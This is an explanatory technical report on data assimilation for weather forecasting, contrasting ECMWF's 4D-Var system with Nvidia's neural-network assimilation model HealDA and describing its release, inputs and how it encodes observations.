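# Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation and AI-generated starting states for weather forecasts

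## What a forecast's starting state is and why its errors matter

A weather forecast begins with a starting state, which is an estimate of the current temperature, wind, humidity and pressure over the whole globe, at the surface and at many heights above it. A forecast model then computes how that state will change over the coming hours and days. No instrument measures the full starting state, so weather centres estimate it from scattered observations through data assimilation. For decades, physics-based systems did both the data assimilation and the forecasting. Between 2022 and 2025, AI models came to match or beat those systems at forecasting with a small fraction of the computation, but nearly all of them still start from states that physics-based systems compute. Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation, which Nvidia built on a neural network called HealDA, is an attempt to use AI for data assimilation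 as well.

### From observation to forecast

Producing a weather forecast takes four steps: observing, assimilating, forecasting and post-processing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) serves 35 states, and its forecasts are the usual benchmark for others. According to Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, in *From space to forecast*, ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day, of which about 60 million pass quality control, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments. Data assimilation turns these into a description of the present atmosphere, which the forecast model carries forward in time. Post-processing then adapts the output to particular places and hazards. For instance, global AI models tend to get the strength of tropical cyclones wrong even when they predict the track well. *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (Beucler,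 Neelin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for Typhoon Saola in 2023, a light statistical correction recovers much of the missing skill for maximum wind speed.

The second step produces a very large table of numbers for the third, with one number for each quantity at each point of a three-dimensional grid. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) lists the quantities used by ECMWF's own AI model. They include temperature, specific humidity, two components of horizontal wind and geopotential (roughly, the height of a pressure surface) at 13 pressure levels, from 1000 hPa near the ground up to 50 hPa, about 20 km high. There are also surface quantities such as surface pressure, temperature at 2 metres, wind at 10 metres and soil moisture. Many AI models use a grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree, about 28 km at the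 equator. On a regular grid with that spacing, which has 1,440 by 721 points, the upper-air quantities alone take up about 67 million numbers. Physics-based models use more levels and often finer grids.

Meteorologists call data assimilation's estimate an *analysis*. It is also the *initial condition* when a forecast model starts from it. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* explains that an analysis combines the latest observations with a short forecast made from the previous analysis. That short forecast is the *background*, the first guess that the new observations correct. A *reanalysis* is the result of running one fixed assimilation system over decades of past observations. The most important one for this report is ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the global atmosphere from 1940 onwards and the main training set for AI weather models.

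### Why observations alone do not supply a starting state

Even a centre with 60 million usable observations a day needs a first guess, partly because surface stations are sparse over the oceans, the deserts and the polar regions. A forecast for several days ahead depends on conditions in all of those places.

Satellites fill much of the gap in coverage, but they mostly measure radiation, from which temperature and humidity must be inferred. Gases in the air absorb and emit radiation at characteristic wavelengths, and the strength of the signal depends on the temperature and humidity of a deep layer of atmosphere. More than one combination of the two can fit the same reading. Other satellite data are also indirect. Radio occultation infers temperature and humidity from the delay of navigation signals that pass through the atmosphere, and some wind estimates come from tracking clouds between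 successive images. Modigliani and colleagues report that forecasting systems, including ECMWF's, still need more wind data.

The measurements also contain errors. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) describes how instruments age, sensors fail and radio interference corrupts signals, and reports that something affects observation quality every week, sometimes every day. Even a perfect thermometer's reading can differ from the grid value, because the thermometer measures the temperature at one spot while the grid value represents an area tens of kilometres across. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017), a review of the field, calls this the error of representativeness and notes that it is hard to estimate.

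There are also usually far fewer observations than values to estimate. Isaksen (2013), in training slides for users of ECMWF's forecasts, gave 11 to 13 million observations against 80 million model variables for each of the two daily corrections. The review gives typical sizes of around ten million observations and a billion unknowns. On a coarse enough grid, the observations can outnumber the unknowns. HealDA takes in about 10 million individual measurements to produce a state of some 3.6 million numbers. Even then, the observations may not determine the whole state, because thousands of readings may describe the same patch of sky while the air over some stretch of ocean has almost none.

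The background makes up for gaps in observation coverage. A forecast model moves air, heat and moisture around the globe according to physical laws, so an observation made yesterday over a well-covered continent still constrains the state over the ocean downwind today. For a long time, centres relied on this to produce usable analyses for the Southern Hemisphere.

### How forecasters measure error

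*Lead time* is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts. Errors grow with lead time, which gives a way to compare systems. If one system's four-day forecast is as accurate as another's three-day forecast, the first system is ahead by a day of lead time.

The simplest score is the *root-mean-square error* (RMSE). It is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and reference across the globe, with each grid point weighted by its area. The reference is usually an analysis or reanalysis, which has errors of its own. Squaring makes large misses count heavily. A forecast that puts a sharp storm 200 km too far east is penalized twice, once where the storm should have been and once where it wrongly appears. A blurred forecast avoids much of that penalty, so a lower RMSE can reflect smoothing.

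An *ensemble* avoids the choice between a sharp guess and a blurred one. It is a set of forecasts, 50 or so at ECMWF, that differ slightly in their starting states or in the model, and its spread represents the uncertainty. The usual error measure for an ensemble is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For a single quantity at a single place it is

The CRPS is the average distance of the members from the true value, minus half the average distance between members over all pairs, including each member paired with itself.

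Suppose the true temperature is 12°C. Two members that both give 14°C are on average 2 degrees off and have no spread, so the score is 2. Two members at 10°C and 14°C are also 2 degrees off on average, but the average distance between members, counting each member's zero distance from itself, is 2. Half of that is subtracted, so the score falls to 1. Lower scores are better, so an ensemble benefits from spread that covers the truth, but needless spread still worsens its score. For a single forecast the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

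The most common variable to score is *Z500*, the geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level, about 5.5 km up. Dividing by the acceleration of gravity converts it from m²/s² to metres of height, so an error of 50 m²/s² puts the pressure surface about 5 metres too high or too low. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ten AI weather models, uses Z500 because it captures the large-scale flow that steers highs, lows and fronts. Z500 is also a smooth field, and all ten models predicted it better than they predicted temperature near the ground, so a good Z500 score does not guarantee a good forecast of local weather.

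### How an initial error grows

The atmosphere is chaotic: two states that differ slightly now will differ a great deal later. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, the paper that introduced Nvidia's model, write the consequence as a short formula:

error at time t ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

Here λ is the error growth rate due to the atmosphere itself (in chaos theory, its dominant Lyapunov exponent), and δλ is the additional growth rate due to the forecast model's faults. Gupta and colleagues take λ to correspond to errors roughly doubling every day, or about 0.69 per day.

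If errors double daily, a forecast that starts with a Z500 error of 25 m²/s² has errors of 50, 100 and 200 after one, two and three days. A second forecast, with the same model and therefore the same growth rate, starts with an error of 50 and has errors of 100, 200 and 400, so it is always as bad as the first will be a day later. Doubling the initial error therefore shortens the lead time by one day, and the loss stays at one day until the errors become so large that they stop growing. In general, multiplying the initial error by k shortens the lead time by log₂(k) doubling times. With daily doubling, an initial error 50% larger shortens it by about 14 hours.

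Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour improvement with about a decade of conventional model development, and the gaps between leading weather centres are much smaller than a day.

The daily doubling is only a rule of thumb, and estimates of the doubling time have changed. Bengtsson and Hodges (2006), in *A note on atmospheric predictability*, trace them from around 5 days in the 1960s, with crude models, to 2.5 days in Edward Lorenz's 1982 study and 1.4 days in 2002. Garg and colleagues put the doubling time of the fastest-growing errors at roughly 1.5 to 2 days. Doubling the initial error shortens a forecast's lead time by one doubling time, so the loss is a day and a half if errors take that long to double.

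Actual scores fit the rule loosely. For ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in 2022, Gupta and colleagues list a Z500 RMSE against ERA5 of 26 m²/s² at the start, 47 after one day and 280 after five. The error nearly doubles on the first day and then doubles about every day and a half. Neither rate measures error growth exactly. The starting figure is probably too low, since ECMWF's analysis and ERA5 come from related systems and share many errors, and the later figures are for the ensemble average, which is smoother than any one forecast.

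The growth rate also depends on the size of the weather system and of the error. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) contrasts the old five-day estimate for large-scale flow with a doubling time of minutes for structures like thunderstorms. A tiny initial error therefore grows quickly in a detailed physics-based model. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in such models, while AI models missed this growth. Larger perturbations grew exponentially over several days in both kinds of model, at a rate that did not depend on their size. The formula is therefore a fair guide to the effect of sizeable errors in an analysis, but it would be a poor guide to how good a forecast from a nearly perfect analysis could be.

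The formula leaves two ways to improve a forecast: reduce δλ or reduce the initial error. AI researchers have mostly worked on reducing δλ. Some of their progress comes from better models, but some is only an effect of the blurring described above, which can push δλ below zero on paper. Gupta and colleagues argue that further gains in the forecast model are getting harder, so reducing the initial error is now more pressing.

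### AI forecast models still need an analysis

The forecasting step changed quickly. In 2022 Nvidia's FourCastNet, a neural network trained on ERA5, produced global forecasts on a quarter-degree grid out to ten days. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast followed in 2023 and beat HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), on most variables and lead times. Later models such as GenCast and FourCastNet3 also beat ENS, the IFS ensemble, on most variables and lead times.

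On 25 February 2025, ECMWF began running its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), daily alongside the IFS. ECMWF (2025) reported that the AIFS improved on some measures by up to 20% and used about a thousand times less energy to make a forecast. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one GPU. An ensemble version followed, and ECMWF (2026) scheduled version 2 of both the original and ensemble systems for 12 May 2026, in an update that also ended HRES as a forecast separate from the ensemble's control run.

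All these models work in much the same way. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere, and in some designs also the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state some hours ahead. It then uses its output as the next input, and repeats this out to ten days or more. This loop does not produce the first state. AIFS uses the same initial conditions as the IFS, and ECMWF states that the ensemble version also relies on physics-based data assimilation. Experimental systems that forecast straight from observations exist, but Beucler and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that most AI weather models begin from an analysed state.

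Real-time forecasts can't start from ERA5, even though the models were trained on it, because it is released too late. According to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026), the preliminary version, ERA5T, appears about five days late and the final version two to three months late. If a model started from the newest ERA5T state, the first five days of its forecast would already have passed. By the ensemble scores above, its Z500 error would have grown about elevenfold in that time. The successor, ERA6, is in production, with the first data due towards the end of 2027, but ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) lists the delay of its preliminary version as still to be confirmed.

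Operational AI forecasts therefore start from the analyses that weather centres compute for their own physics-based models, chiefly the IFS and the American Global Forecast System (GFS). These analyses differ from ERA5 in resolution, in the underlying model and in how they process observations, and the mismatch can increase forecast errors. When Seo and colleagues started four AI models, including AIFS and GraphCast, from GFS analyses for 24 dates in 2023, the forecasts generally had larger errors against ERA5 than forecasts started from ERA5 itself. They conclude that ERA5 suits models trained on it, not that it is the more accurate picture of the atmosphere. To address the mismatch, ECMWF finishes training AIFS on its own operational analyses from 2016 to 2022, which fits the model more closely to the physics-based system that supplies its starting states.

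## Conventional data assimilation: 4D-Var at the European weather centre

ECMWF has computed its analyses by four-dimensional variational assimilation, or 4D-Var, since 1997. 4D-Var looks for the state of the atmosphere at the start of a time window, now 12 hours long, from which a short forecast agrees best with the background and with every usable observation in the window. It gives more weight to information with smaller expected errors.

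### Combining two estimates of one temperature

Suppose that the background gives 10°C for some place and a thermometer there reads 12°C. The background's error variance is 4, which means a typical error of 2 degrees. The thermometer's is 1, a typical error of 1 degree. If neither is biased and their errors are independent, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error lies a fraction 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the way from the background to the observation:

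analysis = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6°C

The analysis has an error variance of 1/(1/4 + 1/1) = 0.8, which is lower than the thermometer's. Even a fairly poor background therefore makes the analysis more accurate than a good reading alone.

The same answer comes from minimizing a *cost function*, which penalizes distance from each of the two estimates:

J(T) = (T − 10)² / (2 × 4) + (T − 12)² / (2 × 1)

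The cost function is 2 at 10°C and 0.5 at 12°C, and has its minimum of 0.4 at 11.6°C. There are more direct ways to average two numbers, but minimising a cost function also works with a billion unknowns and with instruments that measure something other than temperature.

A reading can also correct the background at a place without a thermometer. Suppose a nearby town has a background of 8°C with the same error variance of 4, and the background errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.5. If the background is too cold at the thermometer, it is probably too cold in the town as well. The covariance of the two errors is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the correction in the town is 2/(4 + 1) × 2 = 0.8 degrees. The analysis there is 8.8°C.

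### The 4D-Var cost function

For the whole atmosphere, 4D-Var minimizes a function of the same kind:

J(x₀) = ½ (x₀ − xᵇ)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x₀ − xᵇ) + ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x₀)))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x₀)))

Here x₀ is the state at the start of the window, a list of about a billion numbers at ECMWF's resolution, and xᵇ is the background for the same moment.

The first term measures how far x₀ departs from the background. B is the covariance matrix of the background's errors. Its diagonal holds the variances, like the 4 in the example, and its other entries hold covariances, like the 2 that let the thermometer reading correct the estimate for the nearby town. Covariances also connect different quantities, such as wind and pressure. In the middle latitudes these two are close to a balance, so an error in one usually comes with an error in the other, and a pressure reading should also change the wind estimate.

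The second term adds up the misfits to the observations. ECMWF divides the window into 15-minute slots, and yᵢ holds the observations in slot i. Mᵢ is the forecast model, which carries x₀ forward to that slot. Hᵢ is the observation operator, which computes what each instrument would measure if the atmosphere were in the forecast state. For a thermometer, Hᵢ mostly interpolates from the grid to the station, and for a satellite, it calculates the radiation that would reach the sensor. Rᵢ is the covariance matrix of the observation errors, which *Data assimilation concepts and methods* (Bouttier and Courtier, 1999) defines to include the error of representativeness as well as the instrument's own errors.

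The observation operator made satellite data much more useful. Weather centres used to convert satellite radiation measurements into profiles of temperature and humidity, then assimilate the profiles. The conversion needed a first guess, often taken from climate averages, and errors in that guess ended up in the profiles. According to ECMWF's history *Fifty years of data assimilation at ECMWF* (2025), these profiles had at best a neutral effect on forecasts at most centres. With an observation operator, centres compare the measured radiation with radiation calculated from the model, and the background and other observations help determine which combination of temperature and humidity explains a reading.

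The forecast model in the second term allows 4D-Var to use each observation at the time it was made. Its predecessor at ECMWF, 3D-Var, treated all the observations in a window as simultaneous. Le Dimet and Talagrand (1986), in *Variational algorithms for analysis and assimilation of meteorological observations*, illustrated the difference with a simple case in which a known wind carries some quantity along without changing it. The best fit then gives each parcel of air the average of all the readings along its path. An afternoon reading therefore corrects the morning's state upwind, where the air was that morning.

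ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) lists two further terms in the operational cost function. One limits the strength of fast waves in the analysis. The other allows for forecast model errors within the window, whereas the formula above assumes a perfect model. That assumption caused problems in the stratosphere, where the model's temperatures drifted, and ECMWF says the extra term has corrected much of the bias.

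### The adjoint and the incremental method

Reducing J requires its gradient, which is the effect on J of a small change in each of the billion numbers in x₀. Changing them one at a time and rerunning the model would take a billion runs for a single step of the search. The *adjoint* method computes the whole gradient with one forward run of the model and one backward run of the adjoint code.

For small changes, the forecast model behaves almost like a matrix **M**ᵢ that turns a change at the start of the window into a change at slot i. The adjoint is the transpose of that matrix, and it carries sensitivities in the opposite direction, from slot i back to the start. With **H**ᵢ as the matrix version of the observation operator, the gradient is

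∇J = B⁻¹(x₀ − xᵇ) − Σᵢ **M**ᵢᵀ **H**ᵢᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(Mᵢ(x₀)))

Each term in the sum weights a misfit by the accuracy of the observation. **H**ᵢᵀ then converts it from the instrument's units into the model's quantities, and **M**ᵢᵀ carries it back to the start of the window. Suppose the wind takes 12 hours to carry air from Cork to London, and a London thermometer reads 2 degrees above the forecast at the end of the window. The adjoint turns that misfit into a sensitivity to the temperature near Cork 12 hours earlier, and the search raises the starting temperature there.

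Yoshikazu Sasaki had already proposed variational analysis for meteorology in 1958, but it was not widely used because it was mathematically difficult and would likely need too much computing. Le Dimet and Talagrand took the adjoint from optimal control theory and found it especially well suited to observations spread over time. ECMWF became interested the same year. By ECMWF's own account, its staff were frustrated with optimal interpolation, the method then in use, which applied the weighting formula directly in separate local regions. It produced poor large-scale analyses and gained little from satellite data.

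4D-Var still needed far too much computing. Courtier, Thépaut and Hollingsworth (1994) reported in *A strategy for operational implementation of 4D-Var, using an incremental approach* that assimilating 24 hours of observations by the existing method took as much computing as a four-day forecast. With 4D-Var and 30 steps of the search, it would have taken as much as a 100-day forecast. They first tried *preconditioning*, which rescales the problem so that each step heads more directly towards the minimum. In a test with a coarse model, this cut the number of steps only from 30 to 24, but they needed a tenfold reduction.

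They got that saving by searching for a correction to the background instead of a complete new state. The full model still runs at high resolution to compute the departures dᵢ, the differences between the observations and their simulated values. The search itself uses a coarser, simplified, linear model, and minimizes

J(δx₀) = ½ δx₀ᵀ B⁻¹ δx₀ + ½ Σᵢ (dᵢ − **H**ᵢ**M**ᵢδx₀)ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (dᵢ − **H**ᵢ**M**ᵢδx₀)

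where δx₀ is the correction, or *increment*. This function is quadratic, so it has a single minimum, and standard algorithms find it quickly. The price is that a linear model is accurate only for small corrections. The system therefore adds the increment to the state, reruns the full model, recomputes the departures and searches again. Bannister, in *Variational data assimilation I*, calls the search the inner loop and each new run of the full model the outer loop.

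ECMWF introduced 3D-Var in January 1996 and replaced it with incremental 4D-Var on 25 November 1997. The first version of 4D-Var had a six-hour window and two outer loops, one with 50 search steps and the next with 20. In 2000 ECMWF lengthened the window to 12 hours. A longer window includes more observations to constrain the state. But because the atmosphere is chaotic, the full cost function can develop several minima as the window grows, and the search may converge to the wrong one.

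### One cycle of assimilation

ECMWF's current windows run from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC. A cycle begins by running the full model, which has a grid spacing of about 9 km, from the background through the window. The observation operators compute the departures during this run.

Next, quality control discards data from blacklisted instruments, thins out observations that are very close together, and rejects those that lie too far from the background. The last check can reject correct readings when the background has missed a sudden storm. Later outer loops are less strict and reduce the weight of suspect observations. For conventional instruments, such as weather stations and balloons, ECMWF has used a *Huber norm* since 2009, in which the penalty grows with the square of a small misfit but only in proportion to a large one. This limits how far a single bad thermometer can shift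 the analysis.

Satellite instruments also have systematic errors, which averaging does not remove. ECMWF corrects them during the search by adding bias coefficients to the unknowns and estimating them together with the weather. If the forecast model had a bias of its own, the search might adjust good satellite data to match the faulty model. Observations that need little or no correction guard against this. Modigliani and colleagues describe balloons, aircraft and surface stations as anchors for the system, and radio occultation is an anchor in the stratosphere.

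The system then goes through four outer loops. The grid of the inner-loop model becomes finer each time, from a spacing of very roughly 80 km to 40 km, and each search reuses information from earlier searches about the shape of the cost function. At every step of a search, the linear model runs forwards and the adjoint runs backwards. The steps must run in sequence, so extra processors can speed up only the work within each step. ECMWF has eased the time pressure by letting late observations enter at the later outer loops. It calls this change the main cause of a marked gain in forecast skill between 2018 and 2020.

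After the last search, the linear model carries the increment forward to 3 and 9 hours into the window, and the system adds it to the stored model states at those times. For the window that starts at 09 UTC, this gives analyses for 12 and 18 UTC. A short forecast from an analysis then becomes the next background.

In this way the background carries information from earlier observations. In the single-temperature example, if the typical forecast error doubles every day, the error variance doubles over a 12-hour cycle, so the analysis variance of 0.8 becomes a background variance of 1.6. Adding a new reading with variance 1 gives an analysis variance of about 0.62. After more cycles, the analysis variance settles at 0.5, half that of a single reading. At that point, half of the information in the analysis comes from the latest reading, a quarter from the one before, an eighth from the one before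 that, and so on. This calculation ignores model errors, which would make old readings lose influence faster.

### Background errors and the ensemble of data assimilations

The scalar example took the background's error variance as known. In practice, the covariance matrix B is unknown and too large to store. With a billion unknowns, B has a billion rows and columns, or 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, these would fill four million one-terabyte disks. There are also far too few past forecasts to estimate so many entries, as notes from the University of Reading also point out.

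ECMWF represents B as a set of operations instead of storing the immense matrix. The search uses a transformed variable χ, defined by δx₀ = B^½χ, which turns the background term into a sum of squares. The computer then needs only routines that multiply a vector by B^½ and by its transpose. These routines apply physical balances, such as the one between wind and pressure, and spread corrections over distances that vary with location and scale. Together they form a model of forecast errors, and the analysis depends on how good that model is.

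Its settings have to be estimated indirectly because the true errors are unobservable. Forecasters use substitutes, such as the difference between two forecasts of different lengths for the same moment, collected over many dates. The result is an average over all kinds of weather, but the background is usually much more accurate under a stable high than near a developing storm, so the right weights change with the weather. In the temperature example, the analysis would be 11.0°C with a background variance of 1 and 11.8°C with a variance of 9.

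The *ensemble of data assimilations* estimates the errors of the day. ECMWF runs a set of separate 4D-Var analyses, slightly varying the observations and model states in each to represent the uncertainty in both. The spread among the resulting short forecasts shows where the background is uncertain. The main analysis has taken its error variances from this ensemble since May 2011, and part of its error correlations since November 2013.

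In May 2011, for example, the ensemble indicated large errors around Tropical Cyclone Aere, near the north-eastern Philippines. In an experiment that used these error estimates, pressure readings from land stations also corrected the more uncertain area north-east of the cyclone, and the analysis placed the storm more accurately. The ensemble also supplies the different starting states for ENS, ECMWF's ensemble forecast.

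### The ensemble Kalman filter

The main alternative to 4D-Var, the *ensemble Kalman filter*, does without an adjoint. When the observation operator is linear and all observations apply to one moment, the minimum of the cost function has an explicit formula:

δx = B**H**ᵀ (**H**B**H**ᵀ + R)⁻¹ d

For the single temperature this is 4/(4 + 1) × 2 = 1.6 degrees, as before. The filter estimates the two products that contain B from an ensemble of forecasts. To relate errors in a satellite reading to errors in the wind somewhere else, it simulates the reading for every member and computes the covariance between the simulated readings and the wind across the ensemble. This requires only ordinary runs of the forecast model.

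That saves a great deal of programming, because a variational system needs linear and adjoint versions of the model's code, which programmers must update as the model changes. Jeffrey Anderson, who introduced one form of the filter in 2001 at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, recalls in *25 years of improving predictions* (Snider, 2026) that variational systems took "person-decades of development for each model". The US centre's ensemble assimilation software now works with more than 50 models without changes to their code.

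The filter's weakness is its small number of members. With only a few dozen forecasts, the errors at two distant places can appear related by chance, and an observation at one place would then wrongly change the estimate at the other. Users therefore suppress links beyond a certain distance, which is called *localization*, but this also removes some real links. ECMWF accepts that ensemble methods make better use of parallel computers, but reports that 4D-Var is still more accurate than any other algorithm tested in realistic forecasting systems. It also considers it an open question whether 4D-Var will require too much computation on grids of about a kilometre.

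### What data assimilation costs

Gupta and colleagues report that data assimilation at ECMWF uses about 5,000 CPU node-hours a day, roughly 40% of the computing in the centre's operational breakdown. (A node is one of the separate computers that make up a supercomputer.) They also report that the ensemble of analyses takes about an hour on about 1,800 nodes. All these figures come from one table in Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues (2018), *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS*, which describes the system of July 2018. Four of the table's rows concern analyses, and the main analysis appears twice because ECMWF ran a version with a six-hour window, so that forecasts could start early, as well as the full 12-hour version.

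| Component, run twice a day | Duration (h:min) | Nodes | Node-hours a day, as listed | Duration × nodes × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of data assimilations | 1:02 | 1,820 | 3,761 | 3,761 |
| Background error calculation | 0:35 | 336 | 392 | 392 |
| Main analysis, six-hour window | 0:46 | 704 | 540 | 1,079 |
| Main analysis, 12-hour window | 1:13 | 704 | 307 | 1,713 |
| Total | | | 5,000 | 6,945 |

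The listed figures for data assimilation add up to exactly 5,000 node-hours, or 38% of the 13,197 for all the components in the table. But the daily totals for the two main analyses do not match their durations and node counts. If the durations and node counts are right, data assimilation took about 6,900 node-hours, or 46% of the corrected total. The ensemble accounts for more than half of the data assimilation node-hours by either count.

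The 40% is a share of the forecast production listed in the table, and the share of ECMWF's total computing is much smaller. The table leaves out some production, including the extra runs at 06 and 18 UTC and the processing of observations. Buizza and colleagues estimate that production used nearly 20% of the node-hours of one of ECMWF's two clusters. However, production runs are concentrated in a few hours of the day, and at the peak they occupied about 85% of a cluster's usable nodes. This peak limited the resolution that ECMWF could use.

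The figures also predate ECMWF's move to a computer built by Atos, which replaced the Cray machines it used from 2014 to 2022 (Treiber, 2024, *ECMWF Site Update*). A redesign has since cut the ensemble's computing needs by about 30%, while the main analysis has gone from three outer loops to four, with finer grids. The old figures are therefore a better guide to proportions than to present computing needs. The proportions go back to at least 2013, when Isaksen reported that the assimilation took as much computing power as the ten-day forecast.

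Gupta and colleagues compare ECMWF's hour on 1,800 nodes with HealDA's running time of under a second on one GPU. In that hour, ECMWF produced 25 analyses on an 18 km grid with 137 levels, at about 75 node-hours each. HealDA produces a single analysis per run, on a grid of about 100 km with 13 pressure levels. The difference in detail is far too small to account for the difference in computing time.

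### How ECMWF makes ERA5

ECMWF produces ERA5 with a fixed version of 4D-Var, using the same 12-hour windows but a coarser grid of about 31 km.

ERA5's system is fixed, so forecasts that start from it improve over the years mainly because the observations do. ECMWF uses this to separate the sources of progress, measuring the lead time at which the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the height of the 500 hPa surface falls below 85%. For forecasts from ERA5, this lead time rose from 5.5 days in 2002 to 5.9 days in 2022. For ECMWF's operational forecasts, it rose from 5 days to 6.3. By this rough comparison, better observations added about 0.2 days per decade, and better models and data assimilation together about 0.45.

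The 12-hour window also means that most ERA5 states use observations made after the time they describe. The state for 09 UTC uses data up to 21 UTC, while the state for 20 UTC uses only one hour of later data. A real-time forecast can't have this advantage, which makes fair scoring harder. The later data also affect the training of HealDA, which learns to reproduce ERA5 from observations that end three hours after the analysis time. For a 09 UTC state, the network must match an analysis that used nine more hours of observations.

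## Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation: the release and how the model works

HealDA computes an analysis in a single pass through a neural network, without minimizing a cost function, running a forecast model, or starting from a background. Its developers trained it on two decades of past observations, using the corresponding ERA5 states as targets.

### Release, authors and users

Nvidia announced the model on 26 January 2026, at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society in Houston. It was one of three new models in Earth-2, Nvidia's family of open models and software for weather and climate. Of the other two, Earth-2 Medium Range, built on the Atlas model, forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead, and Earth-2 Nowcasting predicts local storms over the next six hours. Users could download both forecasting models immediately, but Nvidia (2026) listed Global Data Assimilation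 as "coming soon". Its trained weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, on 16 March. The model card, Nvidia's *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026), permits commercial use.

Five of the ten people who wrote the HealDA paper work at Nvidia, two at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and three at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Six of them had already contributed to *Towards end-to-end machine learning models that combine forecast with data assimilation* (Frolov, Slivinski and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a chain of AI models that runs from observations to finished products for users, all trained together to maximize the value of those products. HealDA is one part of such a chain, and Gupta and colleagues trained it without any forecast model because they wanted analyses that any forecast model could use.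 They argue that when developers train both parts together, good forecasts may owe more to the forecast model than to the analysis.

The model card lists the version as v1, and Nvidia's *earth2studio.models.da*, a list of the assimilation models in its software, contains no successor. Nvidia warns there that this part of the software is new and may change without notice. Gupta and colleagues have also published a training recipe, still under construction, that lets users connect their own sources of observations.

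There is little sign so far that anyone uses HealDA in daily forecasting. Nvidia's announcement named more than a dozen organizations that run or are testing Earth-2 models, including weather services, energy companies and insurers. Where it specified which model an organization used, the model was not HealDA. The Israel Meteorological Service, for example, uses a model that adds local detail to coarse forecasts, and the company Brightband runs Medium Range every day. The US National Weather Service was evaluating "the new models", which may include HealDA.

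### The observations

For an analysis at 12 UTC, HealDA uses observations from 15 UTC the day before to 15 UTC the same day, or from 21 hours before the analysis time to 3 hours after it. The observations come from a NOAA archive that holds many of the observations used by the agency's own forecasting systems.

The satellite radiation measurements all come from four types of microwave sounder: AMSU-A, AMSU-B, MHS and ATMS. These instruments measure microwaves that oxygen and water vapour emit, so their readings depend on the temperature and humidity of the air below. HealDA groups all other observations as "conventional". These include data from surface stations, buoys, balloons and aircraft, as well as radio occultation and satellite wind estimates made by tracking clouds or measuring radar echoes off the wind-roughened sea.

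HealDA counts each measured value as a separate observation, so a sounding in five channels is five observations. Gupta and colleagues put the total at about 10 million per analysis. In Nvidia's *HealDA Global Data Assimilation*, a worked example for 00 UTC on 1 January 2024, the software loaded 8.5 million conventional and 4.4 million satellite observations.

The largest omission is infrared sounder data. Infrared sounders measure in many more channels than microwave sounders, but clouds block much of their view and they produce far more data. Gupta and colleagues left them out because microwave sounders work in most cloudy conditions and already cover the globe well. But each microwave channel responds to a deep layer of air, which leaves the vertical detail uncertain. Gupta and colleagues expect that infrared data would constrain the analysis better. They also use a thinned version of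 the data they do include, with observations about one degree apart.

Nvidia's example also includes runs with one of the two groups missing. The errors below are average absolute differences from ERA5.

| Observations used | Z500 error (m²/s²) | Error in temperature at 2 metres (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 51 | 0.80 |
| Satellite sounders only | 165 | 0.85 |
| Conventional only | 571 | 4.33 |

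The sounders clearly matter a great deal, but the error in the table overstates how much. At 571 m²/s², it is about twice that of ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecast, and eight million observations of pressure, wind, temperature and humidity contain enough information to do better. The error is probably so large because the network had learned to rely on the sounders and performed poorly when they were all missing. Gupta and colleagues tested a different group of inputs and found that retraining the network without them recovers much of the lost accuracy. The example also covers only one date, and its average gives the small grid cells near the poles as much weight as the large ones at the equator.

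### Following one satellite reading

Suppose Metop-B, a European polar-orbiting satellite, crosses the North Atlantic at 11:30 UTC. At 45°N 30°W, one of the 15 channels of its AMSU-A sounder measures radiation equivalent to a temperature of 250 K. HealDA has to produce the analysis for 18 UTC.

A reading must first pass a check for impossible values, which for a sounder means anything outside 0 to 400 K. ECMWF's quality control also rejects observations that are too far from the background, but HealDA has no background to compare them with, so a faulty reading of 230 K would pass. For conventional observations other than radio occultation, the check also removes everything above the 200 hPa level, about 12 km up. HealDA estimates the atmosphere up to 50 hPa, so between 200 and 50 hPa it depends on the sounders and radio occultation.

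HealDA then encodes the circumstances of the reading as 28 numbers. The reading is 6.5 hours older than the analysis, which gives −6.5/24 = −0.27 and its square, 0.07. The local solar time, 11.5 − 30/15 = 9.5 hours, is encoded with sines and cosines, so that a minute before midnight and a minute after it have almost the same values. If the instrument was pointed 30 degrees to the side, the scan angle gives 30/50 = 0.6 and its square, 0.36. The angle matters because a slanted view passes through more air, so more of the signal comes from higher up. Four more numbers describe the directions of the satellite and the Sun as seen from the ground. The remaining 16 are for height and pressure, and are zero here because a sounder's reading does not come from a single height.

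A small neural network combines the reading, these 28 numbers and a learned code for the type of observation into 31 new numbers. HealDA puts the original reading in front of them to form a list of 32 numbers, called the reading's *token*.

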